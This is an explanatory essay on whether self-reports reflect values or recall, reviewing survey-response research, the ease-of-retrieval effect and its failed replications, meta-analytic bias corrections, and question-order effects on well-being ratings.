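# Do self-reports show what people value, or what comes to mind and what they remember?

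## What is a self-report, and what would it mean for one to be accurate?

A self-report is an answer that a person or an AI system gives about its own states, traits, values or reasons. Much of what social scientists know about attitudes, personality, habits and well-being comes from self-reports, because nobody has a way to measure many of them from outside. Doctors, therapists and pollsters also depend on self-reports, and AI developers now ask language models similar questions. Psychologists have argued for about half a century over whether the answers describe something respondents value or whatever came to mind when they were asked.

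Suppose an interviewer asks Ruth, "How much does honesty matter to you?", and shows her a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). Ruth says 9 after a few seconds, during which she does more mental work than is apparent from her answer.

### Four steps to an answer

Psychologists who study surveys divide answering a question into four tasks: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and editing the response (Schwarz, 2003, *Self-Reports in Consumer Research*).

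Ruth has to decide what the interviewer means by honesty. It could mean never lying, volunteering unwelcome truths, or paying all her taxes. She will look for hints, and may find some that the interviewer didn't intend. *Response alternatives* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1990) describes a survey in which German adults rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Some respondents saw the points numbered from 0 to 10, others from −5 to +5. On the first scale, 34% placed themselves between 0 and 5, but only 13% chose the equivalent points, −5 to 0, on the second. Follow-up experiments traced the difference to how people interpreted the bottom label. They took "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it was next to a 0, and outright failure when it was next to a −5. Ruth could likewise interpret the bottom of her scale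 as indifference to honesty or as a preference for deceit.

Next Ruth needs material to judge from, such as things she has done or opinions she has voiced. The form of the question affects what she finds. Strack and Schwarz's *Asking Questions* cites a survey about the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of options, 61.5% of respondents picked it. When respondents had to come up with their own answer, 4.6% gave one of that kind. The list may have reminded people of something they cared about and had overlooked, or it may have shown them what sort of answer the researchers wanted. The two percentages are consistent with either explanation. If Ruth judges her honesty by how easily examples of it come to mind, she is using what psychologists call the availability heuristic.

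She then has to turn the material into a judgement of how much honesty matters to her. The question doesn't say what she should compare it with, which could be kindness, money or how much honesty matters to her neighbours. She may also slip into answering an easier question, such as whether she is an honest person, which is called question substitution.

Last, she fits the judgement to the scale, perhaps adding a point to make a good impression. Using words instead of numbers would not remove the difficulty. Wright, Wolff and colleagues (2022), in *The choice of response alternatives in COVID-19 social science surveys*, analysed answers from about 646,000 people in thirty countries. Respondents described their hand washing in words such as "frequently" and also estimated how many times they had cleaned their hands the day before. The words alone accounted for 11.9% of the variation in the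 (log-transformed) numbers. Adding each person's country raised this to 17.7%, and almost all of the gain came from the country's average amount of hand cleaning. In countries where people wash more, "frequently" means more washes. Two people who call honesty "very important" may also mean different degrees of importance, though there is no count to compare their answers with.

### Television and the range of the scale

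The four steps do not run in strict order. Respondents see the response options before they have finished thinking, and can use them to reach an answer as well as to express it. In the standard demonstration, published in 1985, Schwarz, Hippler and two colleagues asked 132 people how much television they watched a day and gave each person one of two sets of options.

| Low-range options | Chosen by | High-range options | Chosen by |
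|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5% | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7% | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7% |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7% | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0.0% |

Both sets of options have a boundary at two and a half hours, so the answers can be compared. Among respondents given the low-range options, 16.2% reported watching more than that, compared with 37.5% of those given the high-range options. Both figures cannot be right for the same population, but the experiment cannot show which is closer to the truth because nobody recorded how much these people actually watched.

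Schwarz and Hippler explain the gap by how people remember routine. Evenings in front of the television are so alike that they blend together in memory, and respondents who cannot count them have to estimate. They assume that the researcher knows roughly how much people watch and has put the typical amount in the middle of the scale, and they place themselves around that middle. On this account, the error arises while people form the judgement, because they use information from the response format. Two further findings fit this explanation. The effect disappears when respondents can first refresh their memory by leafing through a programme guide, and it grows when they report on somebody else's behaviour, which they remember less well.

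Differences between age groups also suggest that response scales influence answers most when people remember least about what they are reporting. Schwarz reports that among adults aged 60 to 90, 19% said they ate red meat ten or more times a month when they answered on a low-range scale, and 63% did when they answered on a high-range one. Among adults aged 29 to 40, the shift was much smaller, from 24% to 43%. For headaches, the pattern reversed. The share reporting at least two a month rose from 37% to 56% in the younger group but hardly changed in the older group (11% and 10%), who watch their health more closely.

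The television result has replicated better than many from its period. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated thirteen psychological effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. It was one of the ten that replicated consistently, at close to its original size. Wright and colleagues found the same kind of shift in a randomised online survey of 641 Americans. Of those given low-range options, 42% said they washed their hands seven or more times, compared with 68% of those given high-range options.

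A second finding from the 1985 work bears more directly on values, but the evidence for it is weaker. Respondents who had used the low-range options, which placed them near the top of the scale, later said that television played a more important part in their leisure. They seem to have inferred from their position on the scale that they watched more than most people. Wright and colleagues looked for a similar effect on later answers in seven questions about the pandemic and found no clear sign of one. However, their questions concerned worry about infection and trust in scientists, and none asked how much hand washing itself mattered, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

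Until the 1980s, most survey researchers assumed, as Strack and Schwarz describe it, that respondents looked inward, found the true value of their attitude and reported it unless they had a reason to lie. The television experiment is hard to reconcile with that view, since people had no more reason to lie on one scale than on the other. But people work out their hours of television from memory and arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show whether they can find a value by looking inward.

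### Introspection and self-interpretation

Ruth could have reached her 9 in two different ways. She might have noticed a pull towards telling the truth, or discomfort at the thought of lying. This would be introspection, which means learning about one's own mental states by a route that other people do not have. Or she might have reasoned that she once returned a lost wallet, that she gets angry at politicians who lie, and that people like her generally care about honesty. This would be self-interpretation, which means working out one's own mental states from one's behaviour and from general beliefs, as an onlooker would. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, illustrate the difference with the example of a person who has a song in her head. She can hear the song playing there, or she can notice that she has been humming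 and infer that it must be.

Introspection and self-interpretation can both lead to a correct answer, so an accurate self-report alone is not evidence of introspection. Evidence of introspection requires showing privileged access, meaning information about one's own states that an equally informed onlooker lacks. Researchers test for this by comparing people's self-reports with observers' descriptions of them. Morris and colleagues had people make a series of choices and describe how they had made them. They then showed each person's choices to a stranger, who described how that person had chosen. Strangers were paid more for greater accuracy, to reduce the risk that they would do badly out of boredom. If strangers describe the choices as well as the choosers do, self-interpretation is enough to explain the choosers' accuracy. If the choosers do better, they must have drawn on something the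 strangers did not have.

People may describe their own choices more accurately than a stranger does without using introspection. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who assumes she will accept a small home for a good location because she lives in Manhattan. A stranger who knew where she lived could reason the same way. The comparison therefore isolates introspection only to the extent that both people have the same background knowledge. Equal accuracy is also ambiguous, since people may have an inner source of information and fail to consult it, or the choices may be easy for anyone to interpret.

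### What to check the answer against

Comparing the accuracy of a person's self-report with that of a stranger's judgment requires a criterion, an independent fact that both people are trying to get right. If Ruth had reported her age, a researcher could check her birth certificate. No such document exists for how much she values honesty, so anyone who wants to call her rating of 9 accurate has to choose another criterion.

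One candidate is a set of fitted weights, the importance of each attribute as a statistician estimates it from a series of choices. Ruth might choose many times between two job offers that differ in pay, in travelling time and in how honest the employer is. In the simplest model each offer has a value

value = (w₁ × pay) + (w₂ × travelling time) + (w₃ × honesty)

and Ruth tends to take the offer with the higher value. The analyst looks for the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ under which the choices she made are most probable, and sets them beside her reported weights, the importance she says she gave to each attribute. This puts numbers on both sides. The fitted numbers, though, are only as good as the model behind them. Somebody who looks at pay and ignores everything else is not adding up weighted attributes at all.

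A researcher could also watch what Ruth does and count how often she tells the truth when doing so hurts her. This would measure actual behaviour, but behaviour has many causes besides a person's values. A woman who values honesty may still lie to an employer who punishes candour.

Ruth's rating can also be checked against experienced evaluation, which is how good or bad something feels moment by moment as it happens. If honesty matters to her, we might expect lying to feel bad at the time. Her judgment a week later would be a remembered evaluation, which can differ. The last possible check is reflective endorsement, which is whether she would stand by the 9 after reviewing her own record and thinking carefully. This comes closest to what many people mean by a value, but it is also a self-report, and thinking about her view may change it instead of revealing it.

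One answer can match some of these standards and miss others. Imagine that Ruth regularly gives up pay to work for an honest employer, but lies to her sister about money most weeks. She feels little when she lies, though on reflection she thinks it is wrong. Her rating of 9 agrees with her fitted weights and her considered view, but not with her conduct towards her sister or her feelings at the time. A researcher would conclude that she knows her own values well after measuring only her job choices, but that she does not know them after measuring only her lies.

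### Reliability, validity and attenuation

Even when we agree on a standard, we have to use imperfect measures to compare a self-report with it. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same answer when repeated under the same conditions. Validity is how well it reflects what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is perfectly reliable, but its readings are wrong. Similarly, if Ruth says 9 every time because that is what a decent person would say, her answer is reliable but not valid.

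Test theorists treat each observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error, and define reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. A reliability of 0.6 means that 60% of the differences between people's scores are real and 40% are noise. This noise has a predictable effect on correlations, the figures between −1 and 1 that describe how closely two measures rise and fall together. A correlation is the amount by which two measures vary together, divided by the product of their spreads (their standard deviations). Random errors in the two measures have nothing to do with each other, so they add nothing to the top of that fraction. They do widen both spreads, and so they enlarge the bottom. The correlation shrinks, and statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation:

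observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose that people's real regard for honesty and their real tendency to act honestly correlate at 0.8. A researcher measures the first with a questionnaire of reliability 0.6 and the second with a behavioural record of reliability 0.7. Measurement error would lower the expected correlation to 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.52. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a true overlap of 64% would appear as 27%. Even if people knew themselves perfectly, the expected correlation could not exceed about 0.65 with these measures, or about 0.32 with a single question of reliability 0.5 and a single observed act of reliability 0.2.

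A modest correlation between what people say and what they do therefore need not mean poor self-knowledge. A researcher who knows both reliabilities can divide the observed correlation of 0.52 by 0.65 to recover the true correlation of 0.8. This correction assumes that the errors are random and independent. If Ruth fills in the questionnaire and also keeps the diary of her honest acts, her wish to look good can affect both, and the observed correlation may then exceed the true one.

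A correlation is also unaffected by an error that everyone shares equally. If the high-range options led every viewer to add an hour to their estimate, every answer would be an hour too high. But the differences between viewers' answers would stay the same, and so would the correlation with their actual viewing.

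## Do people judge their own traits by how easily examples come to mind?

Suppose the interviewer asks Ruth for some examples of her honesty before asking her to rate it. She may conclude that she is honest if half a dozen come to mind immediately, but begin to doubt it if she can't think of any more after four. She would be using the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 to explain how people judge how common or likely something is.

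In their best-known experiment on the availability heuristic, Tversky and Kahneman read out a list of 39 names, 19 of famous men and 20 of less famous women. Listeners afterwards said the list had more men. When the 19 famous names were women's and the other 20 were men's, they said it had more women. The famous names presumably came to mind more easily, but listeners could also recall about 50% more of them, so they may have compared how many men and women they remembered. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of retrieval as information*, pointed out that other classic evidence for the heuristic has the same flaw, because anything that makes examples easier to recall usually makes people recall more of them too. Shelley Taylor had noted in 1982 that if people merely judge from the examples they recall, the heuristic is close to trivial, since every judgement rests on something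 that comes to mind.

A self-rating could depend on what a person recalls or on how easy it felt to recall it. The two usually lead to the same rating, because someone who has often acted honestly can quickly recall many examples. To separate them, Schwarz and colleagues asked for so many examples that almost anyone would struggle. A person who has just listed twelve assertive acts has more evidence of her assertiveness than a person who has listed six, so she should rate herself higher if she judges by content. If she judges by ease, she should rate herself lower, because she would expect an assertive person to find examples more easily. Psychologists call this second result the ease-of-retrieval effect, in which the felt difficulty of recalling examples changes the judgement, apart from what the person recalls.

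### Six examples or twelve

Forty women at a German university took part in the first experiment. Each described either 6 or 12 situations in which she had behaved assertively and felt at ease, or in which she had behaved unassertively and felt insecure. The researchers said the examples would help them write role-plays for relaxation training. In pretests, most people produced eight or nine examples easily and found it very difficult to get beyond ten. The women then rated their assertiveness, insecurity and anxiety, and the researchers averaged the answers so that higher scores meant greater assertiveness.

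The table gives the average scores from this experiment and the two that followed.

| Experiment | 6 assertive examples | 12 assertive examples | 6 unassertive examples | 12 unassertive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (40 people, scale 1–10) | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Second (158 people, scale 1–9) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Third (78 people, scale 1–9), music could not explain the ease or difficulty | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
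| Third, music could explain it | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

In the first experiment, women who had just written down twelve unassertive acts rated themselves as more assertive than women who had written down twelve assertive ones. The content of the acts alone cannot explain this difference. However, each group had only nine or ten members, and the pattern fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, F(1, 36) = 3.40, p ≈ 0.07. If the task had no effect, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 7% of the time.

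The second experiment, at a teachers' college, found a smaller version of the same pattern, this time statistically significant, F(1, 142) = 6.35, p < 0.02. People who have to find twelve examples may include weak ones, which could make them feel less assertive even if the difficulty of finding examples had no effect. To check this, two judges rated the last two examples written by some of the participants in each group. Those from the long lists were at least as extreme as those from the short lists. The researchers also told some participants that most people found the task easy and others that most people found it hard, expecting them to disregard a difficulty that everyone shared. This information made no significant difference to participants' self-ratings.

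The third experiment gave people another possible explanation for how easy or hard it was to recall examples. Seventy-eight women did the recall task while meditation music played through headphones. The researchers told some of them that the music helped people remember assertive moments, and told the rest that it helped people remember insecure ones. A woman who struggled to find twelve assertive moments could blame the music if she thought it brought back insecure ones, but not if she thought it brought back assertive ones. A woman who quickly thought of six assertive moments might credit the music if she believed it helped with those.

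When the music offered no explanation for how easy or hard recall felt, self-ratings followed that feeling, as before. When it did offer one, the pattern reversed, and women rated themselves as more assertive after twelve assertive examples (4.8) than after six (3.9). The difference between the two patterns was the strongest result in the series, F(1, 70) = 9.75. Schwarz and colleagues report p < 0.001, but an F of that size gives a value nearer 0.003. If this difference is real, it is hard to explain unless people judge themselves partly by a feeling of ease or difficulty, which they can trust or discount. But the groups again had nine or ten members, and the separate comparisons between six and twelve examples were weak. The women also did not report significantly more difficulty with twelve examples than with six (6.7 against 5.9 on a nine-point scale).

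Schwarz and colleagues also relied on correlations. In the first experiment, the harder women found it to recall unassertive behaviour, the more assertive they said they were (r = 0.66). This fits the idea that they judged their assertiveness by how hard recall was, but we would also expect it if they already knew how assertive they were from some other source. An assertive woman has fewer unassertive moments to recall, so she finds it harder to think of them.

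In 1998 a team at the University of Michigan applied the method to how people judge their own memory. They had students recall either 4 or 12 events from childhood and then asked whether there were large parts of their childhood that they could not remember. Of those who had recalled four events, 19% (4 of 21) said yes, compared with 46% (13 of 28) of those who had recalled twelve. Among students who answered before recalling anything, the figure was 37%. When the researchers mentioned beforehand that most people find such events difficult to recall, the figure after twelve events dropped to 27%. The groups were small. Memory is also a special case, because difficulty in recalling childhood events is itself some evidence about how well a person remembers childhood, while difficulty in thinking of twelve assertive acts mostly reflects the number requested.

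### What 263 studies found

Researchers later compared the effects of asking for few or many examples on judgements of products, politicians, health risks and much else. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) combined 582 effects from 263 studies in 142 papers, including dissertations and unpublished work. In some conditions, researchers had expected the usual effect to shrink or reverse. In the others, when people judged the thing they had been recalling, the average correlation between asking for fewer examples and giving a stronger judgement was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.28), which Weingarten and Hutchinson call a medium-sized effect.

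They then asked how much of the effect was due to felt ease. In 143 cases, they had data on both how easy people found the task and what judgments they made. A statistical model divided the effect into a part explained by reported ease (0.114) and a remainder (0.105), so ease accounted for roughly half. The remainder has no agreed explanation. People who have to list many examples may also think of more counterexamples, which would mean that what they recall also affects their judgments. They may also feel less confident in a long list.

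Even the half attributed to ease in the model is uncertain, because it depends on the same kind of correlation as the 0.66 above. Weingarten and Hutchinson give the example of people who find every task easy because they feel very assertive. When the researchers allowed for plausible amounts of this influence and of measurement error, the part due to ease was usually smaller than the rest.

Their data also showed signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with significant results to be published more often. Unpublished studies had smaller effects than published ones. Excluding the very largest studies, groups averaged 25 people, which gives a simple comparison of two groups only a 45% chance of detecting an effect of average size. Correcting for the bias reduced the average effect from 0.25 to 0.19, 0.16 or 0.10, depending on the method. Weingarten and Hutchinson concluded that the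 effect was robust but that bias had inflated it by up to a third. They had predicted that people would trust their feelings more when recalling and judging their own behaviour, but effects in the usual conditions were smaller when the task was about the participants themselves.

### The large replications

Other researchers have replicated the television experiment in the previous section, which Schwarz also helped to design, but the assertiveness experiments have not held up as well. Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, tested seven well-known findings on representative samples of American adults. Six replicated, though the effects were weaker. The ease-of-retrieval effect did not, and Yeager and colleagues say nobody had successfully replicated it with students either. That test included about 1,325 people and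 found F(1, 1323) = 1.31, p = 0.25, according to the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog post *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* on Replication Index.

Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer reached the same result in 2021 while studying whether felt ease affects how confident eyewitnesses are when they identify a suspect. In three studies with 343, 350 and 312 participants, it did not. They then repeated the original assertiveness experiment with 661 people, more than sixteen times as many as in 1990, and again found no evidence of an effect. Participants found the longer task harder in three of the four studies, so the procedure generally produced the feeling of difficulty, but people did not use it in their judgements.

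Neither result was significant, but both studies were large enough to rule out an effect of 0.25 on ratings of assertiveness, as well as the corrected figure of 0.19. Converted to correlations, the results are about 0.03 for Yeager and colleagues, with a margin of error of roughly 0.05, and about 0.05 for Groncki and colleagues, with a margin of roughly 0.08. The correlation for Groncki and colleagues is calculated from the F of 1.34 that Schimmack reports.

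### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Schimmack reanalysed the data that Weingarten and Hutchinson had made public and concluded that the average effect is close to zero. The two analyses correct for publication bias by the same reasoning. With 50 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, while with 1,300 participants 0.05 is enough. If journals mostly print significant results, the small studies in print will show larger effects than the large ones. An analyst can fit a line to this trend,

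estimated effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

where the standard error measures how imprecise each study is. The number b₀ is then the effect we would expect from a study so large that it had no sampling error at all.

A variant uses the square of the standard error, which gives a curve that flattens out among the large studies and usually a higher b₀. The conventional advice is to use the curve's b₀ if the line's b₀ differs significantly from zero, and the line's otherwise. Weingarten and Hutchinson got a significant b₀ of 0.10 from the line, so they used the curve's 0.19. Under this rule, a fairly small drop in the line's b₀ can make it non-significant and change the final answer from 0.19 to almost nothing.

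Weighting produced such a change. Schimmack closely reproduced the published figures by giving every data point the same weight, however few people it represented. When he weighted each one by its sample size, the line's b₀ fell to 0.006, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.05. Which weighting is better depends partly on whether the studies all estimate the same effect. Larger studies should dominate the result if they do, but not if the true effect differs from study to study, because even a very large study then estimates only one of many effects.

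Weingarten and Hutchinson mainly assumed that the effect differs between studies. When they assumed a single effect for all studies, their uncorrected average dropped from 0.25 to 0.14. They traced the drop to some very large unpublished studies by Yeager and Krosnick; without those studies, the average was 0.24. Schimmack acknowledges that a few large samples also strongly influence his weighted result. His reanalysis is therefore not fully independent of the failed test on American adults.

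The two analyses also differ in what they count as a result. One dissertation in the data tested 198 children, about half of whom did the easier version of the task. Its author reported the results separately by age and topic, and Weingarten and Hutchinson entered several of them as separate effects, each based on fewer than ten children. These small, non-significant entries make it look as if small studies with weak results had been reported all along. That makes the trend across study sizes less steep and raises b₀.

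Schimmack then collected a new set of 128 published studies, including some from after 2014, and used only the test of each study's main claim. The average effect was 0.34 before correction. After correction, it was 0.02 with equal weights and −0.02 with weights for sample size, so the choice of weighting hardly mattered here. He also found that 83% of the tests were significant, although the distribution of their results suggested that only about 8% of all such tests would be. The 8% comes from a model and could be far off. But Weingarten and Hutchinson's own figure of 45% for a typical comparison is also far below 83%, although some studies used more powerful tests than a simple comparison of two groups.

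The blog post has not gone through peer review. Schimmack left out unpublished work and kept only the test most likely to have got each paper published. This selected the results that bias affects most, so the estimate depends heavily on the correction. Such corrections can be wrong if small and large studies differ in other ways, such as how carefully the researchers ran them. For self-ratings of assertiveness, though, two large studies tested for the effect directly and did not find it, so the evidence there doesn't depend on choosing the right correction.

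### Could the effect depend on circumstances?

Defenders of the effect argue that people rely on how easy recall feels only when they think it is informative, and that the theory predicts when they will. In the conditions where researchers expected the effect to shrink or reverse, Weingarten and Hutchinson found an average effect of −0.18. It tended to reverse when people already held firm attitudes, when they were encouraged to think more carefully, or when, as with the music, they had another explanation for their difficulty. Kahneman was impressed by such reversals, and argued in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that researchers who can reverse a pattern of behaviour have shown that they understand it.

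The reversals are less convincing if researchers published mainly the experiments that came out as predicted, since selective publication can make reversals look as well supported as the original effect. Weingarten and Hutchinson tested for this bias and did not find much in these conditions, which favours the defenders. However, the predictions have not always been consistent. Two early papers reported that people with a personal stake in the topic ignored felt ease and went by content. A later group argued that such people should pay more attention to felt ease, and the meta-analysis slightly supported this second view. Differences in circumstances also do not easily explain the failed replication by Groncki and colleagues, because they set out to reproduce the original experiment.

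A more specific defence is that assertiveness was a poor choice of trait. Adults have had years to form a view of their own assertiveness, and that view barely changes from one situation to another. Felt ease might matter more when people have little else to go on. Schimmack thinks the effect has no credible support in general, but he picks out a few published experiments with stronger results that fit this idea. In one set, people who had recalled a few low-priced products thought a shop was cheaper than did people who had recalled many. In another, which resembles the childhood study, people rated their memory of an event such as New Year's Eve as worse after having to recall many facts about it. He recommends preregistered replications of these experiments, in which researchers publish their analysis plan beforehand.

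*Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments, with 392 participants in total, that used a different task in which people had very little other information to base their judgements on. In the first, people saw the logos of four invented brands, each shown with four pleasant and four unpleasant words. Half the participants then had to recall one word for each brand, and the other half had to recall four. They recalled only pleasant words for two of the brands and only unpleasant words for the other two. If felt ease mattered, people should have liked a brand more after recalling one pleasant word than after struggling to recall four. Recalling more words did feel harder, but there was no evidence in either experiment that it changed how much people liked the brands.

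The words did influence liking more among participants who said that recall had been easy, so Ingendahl and colleagues leave open whether ease from some other source affects judgements. The correlation could also arise because people who had learned the pairings well found them easy to recall and were also more swayed by them in liking or disliking the brands.

### What people recall

All of these failures concern how easy recall feels, so the examples a person recalls may still affect her self-rating. Taylor thought this possibility trivial as a theory of judgement, but it matters a good deal for self-reports. If Ruth mostly recalls occasions on which she behaved well, and rates herself by them, her rating will be too high however easy or hard they were to recall.

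The assertiveness experiments offer little evidence on whether the content of what people recall affects how they rate themselves. No group gave a rating without first recalling something. If we assume that ease of recall makes no difference, we can ignore the number of examples and compare everyone who recalled assertive behaviour with everyone who recalled unassertive behaviour. Their average ratings were about 5.75 and 5.7 in the first experiment, and about 4.95 and 5.0 in the second. Only the third experiment had a visible gap in the expected direction (4.7 and 4.15). The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect of content.

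If people simply added up the evidence they recalled, recalling twelve examples should change their self-ratings more than recalling six. Neither large replication found a significant difference in either direction, which suggests that people were not doing this, unless the effects of content and felt ease cancelled out. They may have recalled the examples and then rated themselves from a settled opinion that a few more minutes of remembering did little to change. Whatever an earlier question brings to mind could have more influence on judgements that people rarely have reason to make and have no settled opinion about.

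## Do people answer an easier question than the one they were asked?

Suppose the interviewer next asks Ruth how satisfied she is with her life as a whole. To answer fully, she would have to consider her health, work, money, family and friendships, decide how much each matters, and combine them. But she answers in about four seconds. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that people asked a hard question often answer an easier, related one without noticing.

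Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, call this attribute substitution and explain it in four steps. Ruth's satisfaction with her whole life is hard to assess, because she has no running total stored in memory. A related attribute, such as her mood or how things are going with her husband, comes to mind at once. She matches its strength to a point on the scale, so a fairly good mood becomes a 7 out of 10. People can even match the seriousness of a crime to the loudness of a tone. Finally, Ruth could check whether the interviewer was asking about her mood, but she probably won't, because the 7 already feels like an answer.

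Frederick's best-known puzzle shows how weak the checking can be. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is five cents, but about half the students who tried it at Princeton and Michigan said ten cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman recalled that his first paper with Tversky found systematic errors even in the casual statistical judgements of researchers who knew statistics well. Ruth has even less chance of catching a mistake, because she can't use arithmetic to check whether 7 is wrong.

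Researchers can test indirectly whether people substitute an easier question by changing the order of the questions in a survey. Asking about one part of life first makes it easier to think of. If people do substitute, their ratings of life as a whole should then correlate more strongly with their ratings of that part.

### Dating, marriage and question order

Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, asked 180 University of Illinois students how happy they were with life in general, on a scale from 1 to 11, and how many times a month they normally went out on a date. When the general question came first, happiness had almost no correlation with dating (r = −0.12). The correlation was 0.66 in another group, which answered the dating question at the end of one page and the general question at the top of the next. Each group had only 60 students, so the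 true correlation in the second group could be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.78, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The work appeared in a journal the next year as *Priming and communication*.

In a companion experiment, the researchers asked another 180 students how happy they were with their dating, and the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.55. Both questions used the same scale, so some students may have ticked the same number twice, which couldn't happen when students first wrote down how many dates they had been on.

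The order of the questions changed which students called themselves happy, but it made no significant difference to average happiness. A researcher looking for the causes of happiness would have concluded from one questionnaire that dating was irrelevant, and from the other that it was among the most important things in a student's life.

A simple model shows how much people's thinking would have to change to produce this result. Suppose each student's answer is a weighted average of dating and everything else:

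satisfaction = w × dating + (1 − w) × everything else

If the two parts are independent and vary equally across students, the correlation between satisfaction and dating is

r = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

The correlation is 0.1 / √(0.01 + 0.81), or about 0.11, when dating has a weight of 0.1. It rises to 0.45 / √(0.2025 + 0.3025), or about 0.63, when the weight is 0.45. The correlation goes from negligible to strong even though dating still counts for less than half of the answer.

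The correlation would also be 0.66 if 66% of the students simply reported how their dating was going and the rest ignored dating completely (assuming both kinds of answer vary equally). The first group would be answering an easier question, as Kahneman and Frederick describe. In the weighted average, everyone answers the question about life as a whole but gives one part of it more weight than before. That might be too much weight, or it might correct an oversight. A correlation across a group can't distinguish these possibilities.

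Questions about marriage gave similar results. In *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, Schwarz and Strack describe a study in which satisfaction with marriage and with life correlated at 0.32 when the question about life came first, and at 0.67 when the question about marriage did. When people had also answered questions about their job and leisure beforehand, the correlation was 0.46. Schwarz and Strack think that people stop searching their memories once they have enough material to feel reasonably sure of their judgement. Someone who has just thought about her job and leisure as well as her marriage has more material to use, so her marriage affects her answer less.

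### What the respondent thinks the question means

The researchers gave a third group in each study the specific question first, but introduced the two questions together. The students read that the survey would now ask about dating and life in general, "two areas of life that may be important for people's overall well-being". This should have made dating at least as easy to think of as before, yet the correlation fell most of the way back.

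| Specific question | General question first | Specific question first | Specific question first, with joint introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness with dating | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Number of dates a month | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Satisfaction with marriage | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Strack and his colleagues attribute the drop to conversational norms. The philosopher Paul Grice had argued that speakers try to tell their listeners something new. If a friend asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?", the second question seems to be about the children, because the friend has already heard about the wife. The joint introduction made the two survey questions part of one conversation, so respondents took the general question to be about the rest of their lives. When the researchers asked people outright how satisfied they were aside from their marriage, the correlation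 was 0.20, close to the 0.18 that the joint introduction produced.

In a 1979 American survey, 52.4% of married people said they were very happy with life in general when asked about that first, but only 38.1% did when asked after a question about their marriage. Most were very happy with their marriages, so thinking about marriage when they rated their lives should have raised the figure. On the conversational account, they may have left marriage out and rated the rest of their lives. Another survey found the opposite, with higher general happiness after a question about marriage than after one about money.

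Two almost identical questions make a cleaner test, because both draw on the same memories. In a study that Schwarz and Strack describe, people rated how happy and how satisfied they were with their lives. The answers correlated at 0.96 when the questions seemed to come from different researchers, and at 0.75 when the same researcher asked them one after the other. It seems unlikely that different things came to mind in the two cases. People probably assumed that one researcher wouldn't ask the same thing twice, and looked for a difference to report.

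Conversational norms therefore offer a rival explanation for some answers that look like substitution. Respondents may answer a narrower question than the researcher intended because they sensibly guess that this is what the researcher wants. They also seem able to leave out their dating or their marriage when they have a reason to, which suggests that thinking about a topic doesn't force people to judge their whole lives by it. A defender of substitution can reply that the joint introduction prompted the check that people usually skip. On either view, one sentence on the questionnaire was enough to lower the correlation from 0.66 to 0.15, so the higher figure is not a fixed fact about how students judge their lives.

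### Larger studies of question order

Later researchers had trouble reproducing such large effects. In 2005, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi combined the results of several of their own studies of question order with earlier ones. Lucas (2018) reports in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* that they did not find the big differences of the original experiments, and that most of the studies they reviewed showed only small ones.

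Schimmack and Oishi also argued that question order should seldom matter much. People already think of their health and relationships when they judge their lives, so asking about these first adds little. They don't usually think of the local buses, but a reminder shouldn't affect their answer either, because they don't consider buses important to how their lives are going. Order would have a large effect only if the topic were one that people consider important but tend to forget.

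A web survey of 648 people is hard to reconcile with this argument, because people should consider a topic like health without a reminder. *Question order sensitivity of subjective well-being measures* (2016) reports that the correlation between self-rated health and life satisfaction was 0.313 when the life question came immediately before the health question, 0.508 when the two were apart, and 0.643 when the health question came immediately before the life question. In the weighted-average model, the lowest and highest of these correlations correspond to weights on health of about 0.25 and 0.46.

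The question order also made more difference among people with chronic conditions. Schwarz and Strack had expected smaller effects among people preoccupied with a current concern, because they would think of it anyway. Perhaps people with a long-term illness get used to it, and it comes to mind less often than healthy people suppose. Conversational norms may also have lowered the 0.313. Someone who has just rated her whole life may read the health question more narrowly than she would elsewhere in the survey, as being about her body alone. If so, part of the gap comes from changes in the health ratings, and the model's weights would exaggerate how much people's view of their lives had shifted.

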